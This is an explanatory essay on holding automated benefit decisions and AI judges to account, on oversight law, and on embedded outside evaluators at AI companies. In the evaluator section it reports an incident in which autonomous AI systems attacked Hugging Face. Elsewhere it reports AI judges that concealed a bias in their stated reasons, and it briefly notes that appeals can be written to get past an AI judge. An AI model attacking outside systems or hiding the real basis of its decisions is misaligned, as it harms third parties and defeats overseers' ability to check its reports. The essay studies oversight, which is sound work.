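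In this case the automated process produced the errors, because no people took part. But the auditors took no matching sample of staff decisions, so the audit does not show whether people would have made fewer. VA told the auditors that staff often ignored one of the same rules, which required a long explanation of each decision, and it dropped that rule for everyone after hearing the findings. VA agreed to revise the checklist and said it was moving to a new automation platform, but it objected to how the auditors had sampled claims involving high blood pressure.

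Congress asked VA in 2022 for a plan based on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The auditors found that VA's plan did not disclose these fully automated grants. In July 2026 a VA official told a House hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop. Survivors' death benefits are a different kind of claim, so the statement can be accurate and still mislead listeners.

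### Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorisation

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing AI to help decide, before patients receive certain services, whether to cover them. In the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to assess the requests. When the agency that runs Medicare announced WISeR in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians would make any decision to refuse coverage and that it would pay the companies a share of the spending they averted. A company may therefore earn less if a clinician rejects the AI's advice to refuse a request, but not if the clinician rejects its advice to approve one.

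The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the programme. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) says that records EFF had already published show delays and denials of care, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. It also releases more than 800 further pages. The government's own records are stronger evidence than an outside complaint, but EFF is a critic of the programme and chose how to summarise them. The reports of patient harm also don't establish that the programme caused it.

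Delays and denials alone don't show that the AI made mistakes. WISeR introduced a new approval requirement and AI at the same time, and an approval process run entirely by people would also delay some care and refuse some requests. To find the AI's share of wrongful refusals, an auditor would need the AI's original recommendation in each case, the clinician's decision and an independent judgement of whether Medicare should have paid. The clinicians' override rate would not be enough, because a rate close to zero could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that clinicians approve its refusals without opening the file.

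### South Africa's social grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It is worth R370 (about $23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the government checks applications with software that looks for income in applicants' bank accounts and compares their details with government databases. Rules introduced in 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the software's result as final. Applicants could appeal only online.

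The software could follow its rules and still be wrong. One of its tests treated any bank deposit as a sign of income, although the deposit might have been a loan or money meant for somebody else. An official could have found this out by asking about the deposit, but a second automated check against the same bank data could not have.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants argued in court that the rules unfairly denied the grant to millions of people entitled to it. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that several of the rules were unconstitutional, including those authorising the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 25 August 2026.

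The court ruled that the process was unlawful but did not measure its error rate. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of an estimated 18.3 million people in the target group. The online-only application or other changes to eligibility could explain part of that fall, and some of the people refused may really have had an income. If officials fully examined the circumstances of a random sample of refused applicants, they could estimate how many the automated checks had wrongly excluded.

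### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a check can exist and still fail. The scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they truthfully reported no income. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. In 2023, a Royal Commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

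The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare-benefit claims for manual review, and lacking Dutch nationality raised a claim's risk score. An official reviewed each selected claim but received no explanation of its high score, and so could not check the reasoning behind it. The authority could then demand a full year's benefit back over a minor mistake or a missing payment. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest general administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

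## What accountability requires of a check

Officials and a court both checked the Dutch parents' cases, but neither protected the parents. A check can therefore fail to hold anyone to account, even if it is accurate.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 appeals a year against its refusals, and 2,000 of those refusals are wrong. An AI judge reads every appeal first, sends the ones it considers arguable to an official and closes the rest. It closes 100 of the 2,000 appeals that should succeed and 5,600 of the other 8,000. More than 98% of the appeals it closes deserved to fail. But the 100 people whose appeals were wrongly closed can't tell from that figure that they were wronged, and nobody has to explain the mistake to them or correct it.

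### Five tests, applied to one refusal

One of the 100 is a woman whose claim the agency refused because its software counted a €600 bank deposit as income. The deposit was a loan from her sister.

The agency should know how often the AI judge wrongly closes appeals like hers. On average it closes 5% of the appeals that should succeed. But suppose 200 of those 2,000 appeals should succeed because a deposit wasn't income, and the judge closes 60 of them. Its error rate is 30% for people in her position and about 2% for everyone else. A random audit of closed appeals could reveal this if it included enough deposit cases.

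The check should also be independent of the party it checks. Here the agency that refused the claim chose the AI judge and wrote its instructions, and it saves money each time it closes an appeal. A tribunal or an ombudsman could choose and instruct the judge instead. Independence also depends on what evidence the judge reads. If it reads only the bank record that led to the first system's mistake, it will probably repeat that mistake whoever runs it, so it also needs the woman's letter and the loan agreement. Buying the judge from a different developer helps much less, because models from different developers make many of the same errors.

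She needs reasons that she or an adviser can verify, and "low likelihood of success" gives them nothing to check. If the reasons identify the deposit, the rule that treats it as income and the evidence the judge relied on, she can point out that the loan agreement is missing. But stated reasons can omit something that influenced the decision. AI judges that favoured work labelled as human almost never mentioned the label in their explanations. The agency should therefore keep the model version, the prompt and the input, so that an auditor can rerun the case with one detail changed.

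People need a way to contest the result because even a good checker will make some mistakes. The woman needs to know that an AI judge closed her appeal, and she needs time to respond and access to a person who can reopen it. A way to contest results can't replace audits, because many people never object, as the Los Angeles debt cases show.

Finally, a named body has to answer for the AI judge as a whole. If the woman wins, that body should look for the other 59 people who lost in the same way, reopen their appeals and suspend the AI judge if necessary. Otherwise, her win may change nothing for anyone else, as happened under Robodebt. The software's vendor can't take this role, because it did not refuse the benefit and can't pay it. A minister or agency head can, if a court, auditor or legislature can question them and impose consequences.

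For this appeal, the tests would require records and disclosures like these:

| Test | Keep on file | Tell the claimant | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known error rate | Audit results by type of case and affected group | How often the judge wrongly closes similar appeals | Error rates in both directions, with margins of error |
| Independence | Who chose, paid for and changed the judge | Which evidence it read | Contracts, and any model also used for the first decision |
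| Verifiable reasons | Model version, prompt, input and full output | The rule applied and the passages relied on | The judge's instructions |
| Contest | Each challenge and its outcome | That an AI closed the appeal, and how to reach a person | Number of challenges and share that succeed |
| Named body | Who approved the judge and each change to it | Whom to hold responsible | Faults found, appeals reopened and money repaid |

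Publishing the instructions would let people write appeals designed to get past the judge. This is a serious objection for a system that pays out money, but a weaker one here because a misleading letter could gain at most an official's attention.

The agency could also let the AI judge send appeals forward but never close them. A mistake would then delay the woman's appeal instead of ending it, and the agency could meet the tests more easily. But it would lose most of the saving, because officials would still have to read the 5,700 appeals that the judge would have closed.

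### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or when courts use it to help apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Other articles require the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and entitle those affected to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which go to the agency, not the claimant.

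These requirements were due to apply to benefits and courts from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. If an AI judge closes a claimant's appeal in late 2026, the claimant therefore can't yet rely on Article 14.

She can rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, people keep the right to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely use the third, so her protection would depend on the safeguards in the national law.

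An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every closure. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an AI judge's recommendation could count as the decision if officials almost always follow it.

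The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They allow significant automated decisions in more cases, but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records, as many disability appeals would. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. The organisation must then tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

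In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained overseers and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Because the memorandum is guidance to agencies, it probably doesn't give a claimant grounds to sue.

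A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, comes closest to requiring a known error rate. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the court would apply the standard it uses for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. Judges applying that standard often ask about a method's known error rate. The comment period closed in February 2026, and the rule is not in force. It would not apply to most benefit appeals, because agency hearings generally don't follow the federal rules of evidence.

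None of these texts clearly gives the woman a right to know how often the AI judge wrongly closes appeals like hers. They put more emphasis on involving a person.

### Does requiring human oversight make matters worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green attacked that emphasis in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and add their own biases. The policies also let an agency adopt a flawed system that the public would otherwise reject, by pointing to the official who will supervise it. When the system fails, the blame falls on that official instead of on the people who bought or designed it.

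Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong risk scores, and the Wisconsin judge's departures from the bail tool did no measurable harm. But Green's case for shifting the burden of proof holds as long as nobody can tell in advance whether human oversight will fail. Agencies such as the US Department of Veterans Affairs have run automated tools for years without measuring whether it does.

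Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, respond to this kind of criticism by setting out what effective oversight requires. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an official who only signs off doesn't count. The overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. That depends on the person's skills and motivation, the tools, and the organisation, which has to assign the role explicitly and allow time for it.

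They also divide oversight into layers. In the benefits example, one official would reread individual appeals as the AI judge closes them, a second team would look for patterns across months of closures, and compliance staff would enforce the law. This answers part of Green's objection, because the second team could discover the 30% error rate for deposit cases, which an official who sees one appeal at a time would probably miss.

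The two sides disagree less than it seems. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's point that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and they warn of an "illusion of human control" when overseers carry responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Their most demanding standard is that people and AI together outperform either alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to be uncommon. Gaube and colleagues differ from Green on the burden of proof. An agency could fill in a template for oversight without any evidence that its officials catch errors, but Green's proposal would not let it turn on the system without that evidence.

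### Reviewing decisions that nobody reviews

The AI judge discussed so far stands between a claimant and an official. An AI judge can also review decisions that no official would otherwise look at again, and the case for that use is much stronger.

Shark argues in *AI auditing AI* that people can't keep up with the volume and speed of automated decisions, and that AI auditors could check these decisions continuously and compare outcomes between groups. Human review is also getting scarcer relative to demand. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

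Suppose the agency issues another 40,000 refusals a year that nobody appeals, and 5% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. An AI checker reads them all and flags 60% of the wrong refusals, or 1,200, along with 5% of the right ones, or 1,900. If officials reread those 3,100 files and recognise the errors, 1,200 people get benefits they would otherwise have lost. Rereading 3,100 files chosen at random would help about 155. A checker that misses 40% of errors would be a poor replacement for a careful official, but no official would otherwise have reviewed these refusals.

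The argument holds only while the review adds to existing rights. If the agency described all 40,000 refusals as "reviewed", or used the AI check to justify restricting appeals, the 800 people whose cases the check missed would be worse off than before. Shark calls this danger over-trust, and also raises shared blind spots and the question of who audits the auditor. Shark proposes that people set the standards and make the final judgement. That helps only if someone has the staff to reread the flagged files and a duty to act on what they find.

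AI review could also make an ombudsman more independent of the agency being checked. An ombudsman who can now reread a few hundred files a year could have an AI checker read all of the agency's files, without relying on the agency to choose which ones to review. The agency would still have to hand over the files, and claimants' privacy would need protection.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

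AI companies also make decisions that outsiders can't easily review, such as whether a new model is safe to use or release. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

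In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun work on those terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Сизов (2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the OpenAI agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

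| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and related records |
| Company's control over publication | No veto; can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models |
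| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms give the evaluator more independence in what it can see and whom it can ask. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

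In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticises the programme's narrow scope and evaluators' lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. She says conversations with staff show evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

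Under OpenAI's arrangements, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps because some people with authority over the company will see even the redacted evidence, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

An evaluator's independence depends not only on its access but also on who pays it, who chooses the questions and who can end the arrangement. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also drew up the areas it wants assessors to cover and the principles it wants them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes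 its role closer to a contractor's.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture may test that standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. If Accenture comes to depend on Anthropic for a large share of that business, it will have a reason to avoid findings that could end the relationship.

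*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR fails the test too. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of them, it is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

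METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public, so it does not merely endorse the company's views. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have a harder time verifying METR's reasons. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas it announced that redactions for the embedded team would be limited to preset categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers can't judge whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

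A UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Writing from an evaluator's side, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders may have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they should be able to read its evidence and reach their own view. Otherwise they can't distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also thinks that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Even a fully independent evaluator couldn't report an error rate for such claims.

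Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a reasonable ground for keeping some evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from every public body. A government institute or regulator with secure facilities could read the redacted evidence and report only whether it supports the evaluator's conclusions. If a law also guaranteed evaluators access and funded them through an industry-wide levy, no company could end an inconvenient evaluation by withdrawing consent or funding.
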